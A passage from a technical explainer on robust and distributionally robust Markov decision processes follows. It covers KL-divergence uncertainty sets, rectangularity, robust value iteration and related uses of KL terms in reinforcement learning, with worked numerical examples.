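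The inner searches must also be accurate, because their errors add up over the horizon. An error of e in every search can change the final value by up to γe/(1 − γ). Nilim and El Ghaoui therefore set the inner tolerance at (1 − γ)ε/(2γ). If γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, each worst-case expectation must be accurate to within about 0.006.

Iyengar timed robust and ordinary value iteration on random problems, but he used the chi-square approximation to the KL ball, for which a sorting method finds the worst case exactly without bisection. With 500 states, 10 actions and γ = 0.9, both methods needed just over 150 passes, and the robust one took about 8.8 seconds against 4.7 for the ordinary one. With 2,000 states, it took 650 seconds against 136. With 200 states, the robust method was faster, probably because the code was inefficient, and Iyengar says that both programs need optimising. The times are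 therefore a poor guide to the speed of the KL computation, but the number of passes is more reliable because it agrees with the contraction argument.

Other standard methods are harder to adapt to the robust setting. Ordinary policy iteration evaluates a policy by solving a system of linear equations, but the robust version solves a convex optimisation problem. Iyengar considers this too much computation for most applications and suggests replacing it with a few steps of value iteration. He found no tractable robust counterpart to the usual linear programme for Markov decision processes, because the inner minimum makes its constraints non-convex.

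*Conic Reformulations for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization and Applications* (2020) gives an alternative to bisection. It rewrites problems with a KL limit as exponential-cone programmes, a class of convex problems that general-purpose solvers can handle. This is useful if the decision has its own constraints, such as a budget, but bisection is simpler for the single expectation in a Bellman update.

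### Very small and very large radii

The table shows how the worst case for the risky action changes with the radius.

| Radius δ | Dual variable λ | Worst failure probability | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0.100 | 9.00 |
| 0.01 | 23.7 | 0.145 | 8.55 |
| 0.0444 | 12.3 | 0.200 | 8.00 |
| 0.1 | 8.8 | 0.257 | 7.43 |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 0.495 | 5.05 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 0.689 | 3.11 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.951 | 0.49 |
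| 2.303 or more | 0 | 1.000 | 0.00 |

As δ approaches zero, λ grows without limit, the tilting disappears and the robust Bellman equation becomes the ordinary one. For a large λ, the first term of g(λ) is approximately the mean minus the variance divided by 2λ. Maximising over λ then gives

worst-case value ≈ mean − √(2δ) × standard deviation,

with the mean and the standard deviation of V(s′) under the nominal model. If the next-state values follow a normal distribution, the formula is exact at every radius. Hu and Hong show that tilting a normal distribution shifts its mean and leaves its variance unchanged.

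The drop in value grows with the square root of the radius, so even a very small radius has a visible effect. The risky action has a standard deviation of 3, so δ = 0.0019, the radius after 1,000 trials, still lowers its value by about 0.19. Halving that drop requires cutting the radius to a quarter.

A distribution that puts all probability on the worst reachable next state has divergence log(1/q). Once δ reaches this level, the adversary can choose that distribution, and the worst case is the lowest reachable value. Hu and Hong prove that λ = 0 is the best choice exactly when this happens. For the risky action, the level is log 10, or about 2.30, and a larger radius does not change the worst case.

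Different state-action pairs reach this point at different radii. If the worst next state has a nominal probability of 0.5, a radius of 0.69 is enough. A probability of one in a million requires 13.8. The level that covers every pair at once is log(1/p), where p is the minimum positive transition probability of the whole nominal model. The 2026 paper by Wang and colleagues shows that from this radius onwards the robust Bellman equation becomes

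V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ × (lowest V(s′) among next states with P0(s′ | s, a) > 0) ].

This is called worst-path planning, since the agent maximises the lowest total reward that any possible sequence of transitions could produce. All that matters about a nominal probability is whether it is zero, so the agent only has to learn which transitions can happen. An action that fails 10 per cent of the time and one that fails 90 per cent of the time are both worth 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer either.

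If the nominal model contains many rare disasters, the policy can come close to worst-path planning at a radius well below the one at which a disaster becomes certain. An event with a nominal probability of 0.001 can reach a probability of about 0.22 at δ = 1, but becomes certain only at δ = 6.9.

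## Is a KL ball an alternative to a rectangular uncertainty set?

No, an uncertainty set can be rectangular and also be built from KL balls. A KL ball is one possible shape for the set at a single place, such as one state-action pair. The whole set is rectangular if the adversary's choice at one place doesn't restrict its choices elsewhere, and most work on robust Markov decision processes uses rectangular sets. The robust value iteration described earlier assumes both properties, with one KL ball around the next-state distribution of each state-action pair and an adversary that chooses freely from every ball.

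The difference shows up when a robot has to lift one object from a high shelf and then another from a low shelf. Each lift fails with nominal probability 0.1, so both succeed with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If each lift has its own KL ball with δ = 0.1, each failure probability can lie anywhere between about 0.001 and 0.257, and the possible pairs fill a square when plotted on two axes. At the worst corner, each lift fails with probability 0.257, and the chance that both succeed falls to 0.743 × 0.743, or about 0.55.

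Suppose instead that the two divergences must add up to at most 0.1. The adversary can still raise either failure probability to 0.257, but only by leaving the other at 0.1. The possible pairs now form a rounded region that touches the sides of the square but not its corners, so this set, unlike the square, is not rectangular, even though both are defined by KL divergence. The adversary does the most harm by splitting the budget equally, which raises both failure probabilities to about 0.207 and lowers the chance of success to about 0.63.

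### Kinds of rectangularity

The literature distinguishes four structures, and a KL limit can go into any of them.

- In an (s,a)-rectangular set, the adversary chooses a next-state distribution separately for every state-action pair. The usual KL version requires KL(P‖P0) ≤ δ for each pair.
- In an s-rectangular set, the adversary chooses separately for every state, but its choices for different actions in the same state can limit one another. For example, the divergences of all the actions in a state may have to add up to at most δ.
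- In an r-rectangular set, every next-state distribution is a mixture of the same r underlying distributions, called factors. The mixing weights are fixed, and the adversary chooses each factor separately. A KL ball can go around each factor.
- An unrestricted set can link any choices at all. The shared budget for the two lifts is an example, and so is a KL ball around the distribution of whole trajectories.

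Two factors could describe how objects behave on dry and wet floors. Suppose a lift fails 5 per cent of the time on a dry floor and 30 per cent on a wet one. A lift then fails 10 per cent of the time at a place that is wet 20 per cent of the time, and 17.5 per cent at a place that is wet half the time. If the adversary raises the failure rate on wet floors to 40 per cent, the rates at both places rise together, to 12 and 22.5 per cent.

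Iyengar borrowed the word "rectangularity" from Epstein and Schneider's work in economics and used it for what are now called (s,a)-rectangular sets. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem introduced s-rectangular sets in 2013. Every (s,a)-rectangular set is also s-rectangular, since an adversary that can choose separately for each state-action pair can also choose separately for each state.

### Where the Bellman equation needs a product

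The robust Bellman equation finds the worst case one state at a time. Iyengar's proof shows why this requires a rectangular set. Consider an agent that takes action a in state s and then follows some policy π′. Let p be the adversary's next-state distribution for the current step and P′ its model for all later steps. The robust value is

min over (p, P′) of Σ p(s′) [ r(s, a) + γ V^π′(s′; P′) ].

The proof replaces this joint minimum with two nested ones:

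min over p of Σ p(s′) [ r(s, a) + γ min over P′ of V^π′(s′; P′) ].

This step uses independence twice. Every P′ must remain available whichever p the adversary chooses, or the adversary could not combine the worst p with the worst P′. A single P′ must also be the worst from every next state s′ at once, because the inner minimum is now inside the sum. An uncertainty set that is a product of separate sets meets both conditions.

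The rest of the proof resembles the ordinary case. The inner minimum is the robust value of π′ from s′, which can't exceed the best robust value V(s′) from there. So no policy does better than

max over a of min over p of Σ p(s′) [ r(s, a) + γ V(s′) ].

An agent can reach this bound, or get arbitrarily close to it, by taking the maximising action now and following a near-optimal policy from the next state. Repeating the argument backwards from the last step proves the equation for a finite horizon, and the contraction property extends it to an infinite horizon.

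With the shared budget of 0.1, the first condition fails. The recursion starts with the second lift, whose highest failure probability under any model in the set is 0.257, so its worst-case success probability is 0.743. The first lift has the same worst case, and the recursion multiplies the two success probabilities to get 0.55. But no model in the set gives both lifts a failure probability of 0.257, and the true worst-case probability that both succeed is 0.63.

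The Bellman equation still has a solution when the uncertainty set is not rectangular. *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) shows that, for a given policy, this solution is always the policy's robust value over the smallest rectangular set that contains the original one. For the two lifts, that larger set is the square. Applying robust value iteration to a non-rectangular set therefore gives a valid lower bound on the robust value, but the bound may be needlessly pessimistic.

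### Why a shared budget can make randomising worthwhile

An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that picks one fixed action in each state, and so does an (s,a)-rectangular robust problem. If the agent randomises, the adversary chooses the worst distribution for each action separately, whatever the agent's probabilities are. The result is a weighted average of the actions' worst-case values, which can't exceed the best of them.

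In an s-rectangular set, the adversary may have to divide one budget among the actions in a state. Suppose two copies of the earlier risky action, each worth 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 0, share a budget of 0.1. If the agent always picks the first copy, the adversary uses the whole budget on it and lowers its value to 7.43. If the agent picks between them with a fair coin, the adversary's best choice is to put 0.05 on each, and the agent gets 7.93. With ten copies picked with equal probability, an even split puts only 0.01 on each, and the value rises to 8.55. The agent then does better than with the safe action, which is worth 8, even though each copy alone is worth less than 8 in the worst case.

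Randomising helps only because the adversary, which knows the agent's probabilities, must fix the distributions for all actions before the agent draws one. If it could wait for the draw, it would use the whole budget on the chosen action, and randomising would gain nothing.

Grand-Clément proves that if an s-rectangular set is convex and compact (bounded and including its boundary, as a KL ball is), some optimal policy has fixed action probabilities in each state. These probabilities can be irrational even in a small problem. In one of his examples, with two states, two actions and whole-number rewards, the only optimal policy takes the first action with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73.

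Such a policy is harder to compute. In an (s,a)-rectangular problem, each Bellman update finds the worst-case value of each action and takes the largest. In an s-rectangular problem, each update solves a small game in which the agent chooses action probabilities and the adversary chooses transition distributions. General methods can solve these games, and faster ones exist for particular kinds of uncertainty set. The 2026 paper *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* belongs to this line of research.

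When the actions in a state share a KL budget δ, we can solve the game by searching over one number. Because the set is convex, the order of play doesn't affect the value of the game, so we can let the adversary move first. It tries to push every action's value down to a common level c. For each action worth more than c under the nominal model, we compute the smallest divergence that lowers its value to c. The adversary can reach c only if these divergences add up to at most δ, so we use bisection to find the level at which they add up to exactly δ.

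Suppose one risky action fails with nominal probability 0.1 and another with 0.15, and each is worth 10 if it succeeds. With δ = 0.1, the search ends at c = 7.66, where each action fails with probability 0.234. The agent should take each action with probability proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the dual variable of the tilt that lowers that action's value to c. This gives about 65 per cent for the first action and 35 per cent for the second. The second action is worse under the nominal model, but using it about a third of the time raises the robust value from 7.43 to 7.66.

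### Are separate balls too pessimistic?

Researchers introduced non-rectangular sets largely because they found rectangular ones too conservative. A rectangular set includes models in which every estimate is wrong in the worst direction at the same time. The comparison for the two lifts, 0.55 with separate balls against 0.63 with a shared budget, seems to support this complaint but isn't quite fair, because the two divergences at the corner of the square add up to 0.2, twice the shared budget.

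A fairer comparison gives both sets the same statistical confidence. Suppose the designer has tried each lift 20 times and 10 per cent of the trials failed. By the earlier chi-square approximation, a shared budget of 0.150 contains the true pair of failure probabilities with 95 per cent confidence. Separate balls need a radius of 0.125 each to match this, because each must contain its own lift's true failure probability with about 97.5 per cent confidence. The table compares the worst-case chance of completing every lift.

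| | Nominal | Shared budget | Separate balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lifts, δ = 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Two lifts, 95 per cent confidence | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Ten lifts, δ = 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Ten lifts, 95 per cent confidence | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

With two lifts, most of the drop from 0.81 comes from having little data, and rectangularity adds only a little. With ten lifts, the worst case under separate balls is less than a fifth of the worst case under the shared budget. Independent estimation errors can occur in any combination, but ten of them are very unlikely to all be close to their limits in the harmful direction.

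The ten lifts in the table are all different. If the robot instead repeats the same lift ten times, there is only one uncertain failure probability and one KL ball. A ball with δ = 0.1 then allows a failure probability of up to 0.257 on every attempt, so the chance of ten successes can fall to 0.05 whether or not the uncertainty set is rectangular. The extra pessimism from rectangularity therefore depends on how many different state-action pairs affect the result.

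The choice also depends on what causes the errors, because a shared budget suits independent estimation errors better than errors with a common physical cause. If the floor is wet, both lifts in the first example become riskier together, so the corner of the square may be more plausible than a model in which only one lift gets worse. A shared budget would then be too optimistic.

Sometimes, however, the corners of a rectangular set are impossible. In an appendix, Iyengar gives an example based on a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, and the decision maker first learns whether it is green and later learns its exact colour. Let b be the fraction of all the balls that are blue. The ball isn't green with probability 1/3 + b, and if it isn't green, it is red with probability (1/3)/(1/3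 + b). When we multiply the two, b cancels and the chance of red is 1/3, as it must be.

A rectangular set lets the adversary use different values of b in the first and second steps. If b can be anything from 0 to 2/3, the adversary can use 0 first and 2/3 second, which makes the chance of red 1/9. Using 2/3 first and 0 second makes it 1. The decision maker knows that exactly a third of the balls are red, but the rectangular set discards this information. Iyengar still considers rectangular sets suitable for many problems with a fixed number of steps, because the sources of error in different periods are often independent.

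In one experiment, he generated random optimal stopping problems, in which an agent decides at each step whether to stop or continue, and put a separate KL set around each row of the estimated transition matrix. At 95 per cent confidence, the robust policies gave up about 15 per cent of the reward available under the nominal model, but their worst-case value was more than 2.5 times that of the ordinary policies. The two kinds of policy apparently differed in only a few critical states.

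The 15 per cent is harder to dismiss given the amount of data. In a problem with 100 states, Iyengar simulated a million transitions, an average of about 10,000 per state. The chi-square formula gives a radius of only about 0.006 for that much data. He described the experiments as preliminary. Their worst case came from the same rectangular set that the robust policy was built for, so they can't show whether the protection was worthwhile in a real environment.

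### Fixed and changing adversaries

The adversary can be fixed, or it can be free to choose a new distribution on each visit to a state. Which is more appropriate depends on how much the environment changes between visits. Iyengar compares a traffic network with a data network. A driver who comes back to the same junction may find that conditions have changed, so a changing adversary is reasonable. Data packets return to a node so quickly that the delays have probably stayed the same.

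The two adversaries are equally harmful to a stationary policy. Once the agent's policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary Markov decision process with the same states. Its actions are the distributions in the uncertainty set, and its reward is the negative of the agent's. An ordinary Markov decision process has an optimal policy that makes the same choice on every visit to a state, so the adversary gains nothing by changing its choice between visits. This argument also needs the set to be rectangular, because in an ordinary Markov decision process the choice in one state doesn't restrict the choices in others.

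A policy that remembers the past can sometimes exploit a fixed adversary. In an example from Grand-Clément, one of two actions leads to a good state with reward 1 and the other to a bad state with reward 0, after which the agent returns to the start. The adversary chooses once which action leads to the good state. With γ = 0.9, the best stationary policy tosses a coin on every visit and earns 2.37. A policy that tosses a coin only on the first visit, and then always takes the action it has learned is good, earns 4.29. If the adversary may swap the actions before each visit, memory doesn't help, and the value is 2.37 again.

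The learning policy succeeds because this set contains only two models, and the agent can distinguish them after a single observation. If the adversary may also choose any mixture of the two, it can make both actions lead to the good state half the time. Observing outcomes then doesn't help the agent choose an action, and no policy, even one with memory, does better than the coin-tossing policy.

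Iyengar wrote that stationary policies are not optimal against a fixed adversary. This is correct for the two-model set, but not for the separate KL balls that most designers use. Grand-Clément proves that any compact (s,a)-rectangular set has a stationary policy π⋆ and a model P⋆ that are best replies to each other. No policy does better than π⋆ under P⋆, so even a policy with memory can't have a higher robust value. A policy with memory may well earn more reward than π⋆ if the real environment is milder than P⋆, but the robust value doesn't measure that.

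### What happens without rectangularity

A non-rectangular set that describes the real links between the errors can be less pessimistic than a rectangular one, but it can also be harder to compute with. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem showed in 2013 that, for general sets, even finding the robust value of one given policy is NP-hard. A fast method for all such problems would therefore also solve a large class of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

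Grand-Clément presents a proof based on one of those problems, which is to decide whether a map of towns and one-way roads has a round trip that visits every town exactly once. Each town becomes a state, and the adversary chooses the probabilities of taking each road. The agent makes no decisions. It starts in its home town and earns a reward of 1 whenever it is there, so the adversary tries to keep it away for as long as possible.

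The uncertainty set also requires the probabilities of the roads into each town to add up to one. If all the traffic from one town goes to a second town, none can go there from any other town, so the adversary's choices at different states limit one another. With N towns, this rule ensures that the average time between visits home is at most N steps. Because of discounting, irregular return times give the agent more reward than regular ones with the same average. The lowest possible value is therefore 1/(1 − γ^N), and the adversary achieves it only if the agent returns after exactly N steps every time. That is possible only if the map has a round trip through every town. With ten towns and γ = 0.9, finding out whether the worst-case value is as low as 1.54 therefore shows whether the map has such a trip.

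This proof applies to general sets and does not show that every non-rectangular set is hard. The example of two lifts with a shared budget took only a few lines of arithmetic. Grand-Clément and his co-authors also mention approximation methods and algorithms for particular non-rectangular sets. But the designer can no longer count on a general method. Often the task is only to evaluate a given policy, as in one study that compared the worst-case costs of two existing screening guidelines for colorectal cancer.

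With general uncertainty sets, the best policy may also have to depend on the full history, and it may change with the probability of starting in each state. But a convex, compact s-rectangular set always has a single policy that is optimal for every distribution over starting states. Grand-Clément proves that no other convex, compact set has this property for all rewards and discount factors.

### Which sets work with the Bellman equation?

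Iyengar claimed in his report that the robust Bellman equation gives the correct value only if the set is rectangular, but he proved only that rectangularity is sufficient. Grand-Clément and colleagues proved that, among convex, compact sets, only s-rectangular ones, which include the (s,a)-rectangular ones, give the correct value for every policy, reward, starting distribution and discount factor. Their proof relies on a condition they call simultaneous solvability, which requires a single model in the set to solve the Bellman equation's separate minimisation problems for all states.

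Grand-Clément and colleagues point out that, for r-rectangular sets, the Bellman equation is guaranteed to solve problems with shared factors only when the reward depends on the current state and action but not on the next state. Papers often state the result without this condition.

If an uncertainty set is not rectangular, the robust Bellman equation can underestimate the worst-case value. Suppose a sorting machine sends each item left with probability q, which is the same in states A and B. The nominal value of q is 0.5, and a KL ball with δ = 0.1 lets it range from 0.28 to 0.72. The agent earns 1 in state A if the item goes left, and 1 in state B if it goes right. It starts in A or B with equal probability, and only the first reward counts. Any change in q that hurts the agent in A helps it equally in B, so the true worst-case value is 0.5. The Bellman equation gives 0.28 because it uses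 a different worst-case q for each state.

This conflict disappears if the reward doesn't depend on the next state. The adversary can then lower the agent's return only through the value of the next state, which is the same wherever the agent came from. For each factor, the distribution with the lowest expected next-state value is therefore the worst choice for every state and action that uses the factor, so one set of choices solves all the minimisation problems.

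The result implies that whenever the Bellman equation gives the correct value for a non-rectangular set, the smallest rectangular set containing it has the same value. In those cases, linking the adversary's choices through shared factors leaves the worst-case value unchanged, so it does not reduce pessimism. A designer who wants the higher value that a shared budget gives for the two lifts has to use a method other than the standard Bellman equation.

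Shared factors can still help, because the designer can pool data from state-action pairs that follow the same factor and draw a smaller ball around it. For example, pooling 20 observations from each of ten such pairs gives 200 observations of one distribution and cuts the radius to a tenth. The resulting policy is less cautious because the designer knows more about each transition, even though the adversary can still choose the worst case everywhere.

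## Does "distributionally robust" mean more than "robust"?

Sometimes it does, but most recent reinforcement learning papers use both terms to mean planning for the worst transition probabilities in a set. Older work treats the transition probabilities as random and plans for the worst distribution over them. Other papers use "distributionally robust" for sets of policies or groups of tasks, so a reader can't tell from the term what a method protects against.

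### Where the longer name comes from

Wang and colleagues' 2026 paper on KL balls uses "robust" in its title and "distributionally robust" in its abstract for the same problem, which is to maximise the worst-case value "over all transition kernels in the uncertainty set". A transition kernel is the full table of transition probabilities. Iyengar (2005), the journal version of the report on robust dynamic programming, describes the same kind of problem without the word "distributionally". Its "robust formulation" works by "associating a set of conditional measures with each state–action pair", which are next-state distributions.

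The adverb comes from distributionally robust optimisation, which studies a single decision x whose payoff u(x, ξ) depends on a random quantity ξ. The decision maker doesn't know the distribution of ξ, only a set C that contains it, and solves

max over x of [ min over μ in C of E_μ[ u(x, ξ) ] ].

In a Markov decision process, ξ could be the next state, in which case μ is a next-state distribution, C can be a KL ball, and the problem is Iyengar's. ξ could also be the table of transition probabilities, which makes μ a distribution over whole models. Both readings fit the formula, so neither use of the name is wrong.

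*Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and their Connection to Risk Measures* (2020) is close to Iyengar's reading. Its models contain a random disturbance, such as customer demand in an inventory problem, and the adversary chooses the distribution of that disturbance. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* defines the two problems separately. In the robust problem, the transition probabilities are unknown but belong to a known set. In the distributionally robust problem, the transition probabilities are random, and their unknown distribution belongs to a known set. The review then calls both "robust" because, with suitable modelling, "both formulations can be converted to each other".

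The name of the set is also an unreliable guide. *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reserves "uncertainty set" for a set of models and "ambiguity set" for a set of distributions over models. But *Rectangularity and duality of distributionally robust Markov Decision Processes* (Li and Shapiro, 2023) uses "ambiguity set" for sets of transition kernels, and *Sample Complexity of Variance-reduced Distributionally Robust Q-learning* (2023) uses it for KL balls around transition and reward distributions.

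### Distributions over models

Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, introduced the version with random transition probabilities. Their policy maximises expected reward under "the most adversarial probability distribution over realizations of the uncertain parameters" that agrees with what the designer knows. The designer describes that knowledge with nested sets, each with its own confidence level, whereas a plain robust problem uses only one set. For example, a narrow set might contain the true parameters with moderate confidence and a wide one with near certainty.

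Suppose the designer knows that the risky action's failure probability, q, is at most 0.15 with probability at least 0.8, and never above 0.5. The adversary now chooses a distribution for q that meets both conditions. It does the most harm by giving probability 0.8 to q = 0.15 and 0.2 to q = 0.5, so the worst mean failure probability is

0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.22,

and the risky action is worth 7.8. With only the outer limit, the adversary could simply choose q = 0.5, and the action would be worth 5. The safe action is worth 8, so the policy avoids the gamble in both cases, but only narrowly in the first. If the limit of 0.15 held with probability 0.9, the worst mean would be 0.185 and the risky action would be worth 8.15. The distributionally robust policy would then take it, while plain robustness over the outer set would still value it at 5.

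The extra information is the reason for the approach. *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust MDPs* (2020) explains that robust policies are often too conservative because they ignore how likely the different models are. Without such information, the two problems are identical. If the designer knows only that q never exceeds 0.5, the adversary can put all its probability on 0.5. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (Chen, Yu and Haskell, 2018) describes the early robust work as the case in which the designer knows only the range of possible parameters.

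*Distributionally Robust Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes* (Yu and Xu, 2015) allows more kinds of information, including means, variances and confidence sets that don't overlap. Another option is a ball around a reference distribution over models, so a KL ball can appear in this version too, but the same radius then means something different.

The earlier lift fails 5 per cent of the time on a dry floor and 30 per cent on a wet one, or 10 per cent overall at a place that is wet 20 per cent of the time. A KL ball with δ = 0.1 around the distribution of floors lets the adversary raise the share of wet floors to about 40 per cent. The mean failure probability is then 14.9 per cent, so if the lift is worth 10 on success and 0 on failure, its worst-case value is 8.51. A ball of the same radius around the next-state distribution gives the earlier figure of 7.43. If the alternative is worth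 8, the robust choice is therefore to lift under the first ball but not under the second.

For a single decision, a KL ball over models is never more pessimistic than a KL ball of equal radius around the models' average next-state distribution. This is because, if we mix the same models in two different proportions, the KL divergence between the resulting next-state distributions is never larger than the divergence between the proportions.

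### When only the mean matters

The value of 7.8 depends on the adversary's distribution only through its mean, 0.22. This is always the case for a single decision, because the expected reward is linear in q. Over several steps, failure probabilities multiply, and the mean determines the value only under further conditions.

Suppose a robot has to complete two different lifts with uncertain failure probabilities q₁ and q₂, so it completes both with probability (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂). If q₁ and q₂ are independent, the expectation of this product depends only on their means. If a wet floor raises both together, the expectation also depends on their covariance. Repeated visits to one state cause the same problem unless the environment draws new parameters on each visit.

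Yu and Xu rely on a lemma by Xu and Mannor that states the result in general. If the parameters of different states are independent and the agent visits each state at most once, a policy's expected reward equals its reward under the mean parameters. The adversary therefore effectively chooses from the set of possible means. Yu and Xu prove that this set is convex and compact, so the problem becomes an ordinary robust one, which the methods described earlier can solve.

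For the risky action, the set of means contains every failure probability from 0 to 0.22. A KL ball around 0.1 with δ = 0.062 has the same upper limit, so it gives the same worst-case value. Once the designer has worked out the means, the distributionally robust problem is the same as a robust one. The distributionally robust formulation adds a different way to decide how large the set should be.

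The reduction fails if one draw of q lasts for the whole run. Suppose q depends on how worn the robot's gripper is, and the robot must complete ten lifts with the same gripper. The table compares the worst-case chances of success when the environment redraws q before each lift and when it draws q only once.

| Task | New draw for each lift | One draw for the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Succeed at one lift | 0.780 | 0.780 |
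| Succeed at all of ten lifts | 0.083 | 0.158 |
| Succeed at least once in two attempts | 0.952 | 0.932 |

With a single draw, at least 80 per cent of robots have a good gripper for all ten lifts, which makes a perfect run almost twice as likely. But a robot with a bad gripper keeps it for the second attempt, so a retry helps less than it would with a new draw. The mean is therefore too pessimistic for the ten lifts and too optimistic for the retry. A policy with memory could also learn from its first few lifts which kind of gripper it has, and the mean doesn't capture this either.

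Yu and Xu remark that their value for the version with new draws is a lower bound for a "stationary" model, which is generally hard to solve. The bound holds if the adversary must keep the same distribution and the environment still draws from it on each visit, as in their infinite-horizon version, because the adversary then has fewer options. The retry shows that the bound can fail if a single draw of the parameters lasts for the whole run.

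One of their experiments shows what the additional information can change. A machine passes through 50 states of wear, and the uncertain quantities are costs rather than transition probabilities. In the last state, leaving the machine alone costs 100 on average with a variance of 800, while repairing it costs 130 on average. Yu and Xu compared three plans:

- The nominal plan uses the mean costs and never repairs the machine.
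- The robust plan allows for costs up to four standard deviations above the mean, or about 213, and repairs the machine one state early to avoid the last state altogether.
- The distributionally robust plan also uses the fact that at least 60 per cent of the probability lies within about 25 of the mean. This lowers the worst mean cost to about 160, which is still more than 130, so the plan waits until the last state and repairs the machine there.

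Over 10,000 runs, the average discounted costs were 0.0018 for the nominal plan, 0.0023 for the distributionally robust plan and 0.0029 for the robust plan. They are tiny because the decision comes after almost 50 steps with a discount factor of 0.8. The nominal plan had the lowest average cost because it used the exact mean costs. Yu and Xu prefer the distributionally robust plan because it avoids the very high costs that the nominal plan sometimes incurs. But their lemma implies that the objective does not measure this kind of risk. If a designer knew the mean costs exactly, the distributionally robust method would also produce the nominal plan.

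### Sets of policies

Smirnova, Dohmatob and Mary (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, also use a KL ball and an adversary, but their ball contains policies. At each state s, the adversary may replace the agent's current policy π with any policy π̃ for which

KL( π̃(· | s) ‖ π(· | s) ) ≤ ε(s).

The transition probabilities stay as they are. The concern is that an agent still in training has only rough estimates of how good its actions are, and may explore dangerous ones as a result. Smirnova and colleagues therefore evaluate each policy as if the agent chose bad actions more often than it really does. The calculation is the familiar exponential tilting, with action probabilities in place of transition probabilities:

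π̃(a | s) is proportional to π(a | s) exp( −Q(s, a)/λ ),

where Q(s, a) is the estimated value of taking action a in state s and λ is again the dual variable.

Suppose the agent takes an action worth 10 with probability 0.9 and explores an action worth 0 with probability 0.1. With ε = 0.1, the adversary raises the probability of the bad action to 0.257, which lowers the policy's value from 9 to 7.43. The numbers match those for the risky action, but here the adversary changes the policy, not the environment. No policy in the ball would represent the good action failing more often after deployment.

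The method makes a difference only for policies that randomise. If a policy always takes the same action, the KL ball around it contains only that policy, like the ball around the safe action.

The radius shrinks as a power of the number of visits to a state, so the policy becomes less cautious as data accumulate and converges to the ordinary optimum. A KL ball meant to cover a changed environment should not shrink this way. The convergence theorem also sets the radius to zero for states with fewer than t/S visits after t iterations, where S is the number of states. These states have the least data, so caution seems most useful there.

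Smirnova and colleagues tested the idea on two simulated walking robots, Hopper and Walker2D, by adding it to soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that learns randomised policies. Over 100 test runs, the standard deviation of the return was 76 per cent lower for Hopper and 78 per cent lower for Walker2D, with no significant change in the average. They trained and tested the robots in the same simulated environments, so the experiment showed steadier behaviour there but did not test it under changed physics. They call their algorithm DR-SAC, the same name as the 2025 algorithm mentioned earlier, whose set contains transition models.

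Later papers point out the difference. *Distributionally Robust Deep Q-Learning* (2025) notes that Smirnova and colleagues define the ambiguity on the policy. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Distortion Risk Measures* (2025), Coache and Jaimungal contrast their set with sets of transition probabilities.

### Groups of tasks

Researchers also call a method distributionally robust, or group-robust, if it trains one policy for several tasks and judges it by the task on which it does worst. If J_k(π) is the expected return of policy π on task k, the objective is

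max over π of [ min over k of J_k(π) ].

An average can't be lower than its lowest term, so the adversary gains nothing by picking a mixture of tasks instead of a single task. We can therefore treat the adversary's set as the set of all possible mixtures.

Suppose 90 per cent of a robot's jobs are on dry floors and 10 per cent on wet ones. One policy has a return of 9 on dry floors and 4 on wet floors, and another has returns of 8 and 7. The first has the higher average, 8.5 against 7.9, but the second is better under the group-robust objective because its worst result is 7 rather than 4. A designer who finds this too cautious could put a KL ball around the usual mixture of jobs. With δ = 0.1, the share of wet floors can rise to 25.7 per cent, and the policies' worst-case averages are nearly equal, at 7.72 and 7.74.

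Each task has its own transition model, so a mixture of tasks is a distribution over models, and the environment draws one model per run. In this case, replacing the distribution with its mean can give the wrong answer. With only a few tasks, we can still evaluate a policy easily by measuring its return on each task and taking the weighted average. The protection covers only the listed tasks. If every training task has a dry or a wet floor, the adversary can't choose an icy one.

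### KL terms without an adversary

Many reinforcement learning algorithms contain a KL divergence that has nothing to do with a worst case. One example is the trust region, which limits how far a policy may move in a single update. Trust region policy optimization, an algorithm from 2015, looks for a better policy π_new subject to

average over visited states of KL( π_old(· | s) ‖ π_new(· | s) ) ≤ δ.

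The agent chooses the policy that seems best from this set, which is defined much like a KL ball and uses the same symbol for the radius. The set is limited because the data come from the old policy, so estimates for very different policies are unreliable. After each update the ball moves to the new policy, so many small steps can add up to a large change.

Another example comes from language models. A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text, so it can be treated as a policy. When developers fine-tune one with reinforcement learning, they often subtract a penalty from the reward to keep the model close to a reference model, usually the version from before this stage of training:

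maximise E[ reward ] − β KL( π ‖ π_ref ).

The fine-tuning objective has no fixed radius. The fine-tuned model can move any distance from π_ref, as long as the gain in reward outweighs β times the KL divergence. The best policy is proportional to π_ref exp(reward/β), which is exponential tilting with the opposite sign.

If the reference model gives an answer with reward 10 nine times out of ten and an answer with reward 0 otherwise, a penalty with β = 8.81 lowers the probability of the zero-reward answer from 0.1 to about 0.034, while an adversary with λ = 8.81 raises it to 0.257. Smirnova and colleagues cover both directions with one expression, λ log E[exp(Q/λ)], where the expectation is over actions from a prior policy. The expression is a smoothed maximum when λ is positive and a smoothed minimum when λ is negative. The methods are easy to confuse because their formulas are similar, but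 a penalty that keeps a model near its reference doesn't account for how the model would perform if users or their questions changed.

KL divergence is also used as a training loss in distributional reinforcement learning, where it compares a predicted return distribution with a target.

### How to tell which meaning a paper uses

A reader can usually tell whether "distributionally robust" means more than "robust" by checking the formal definition of the set for what it contains, what is at its centre, and who chooses from it.

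| Method | What the set contains | Centre | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL ball on the environment | Next-state distributions | Nominal model | Adversary |
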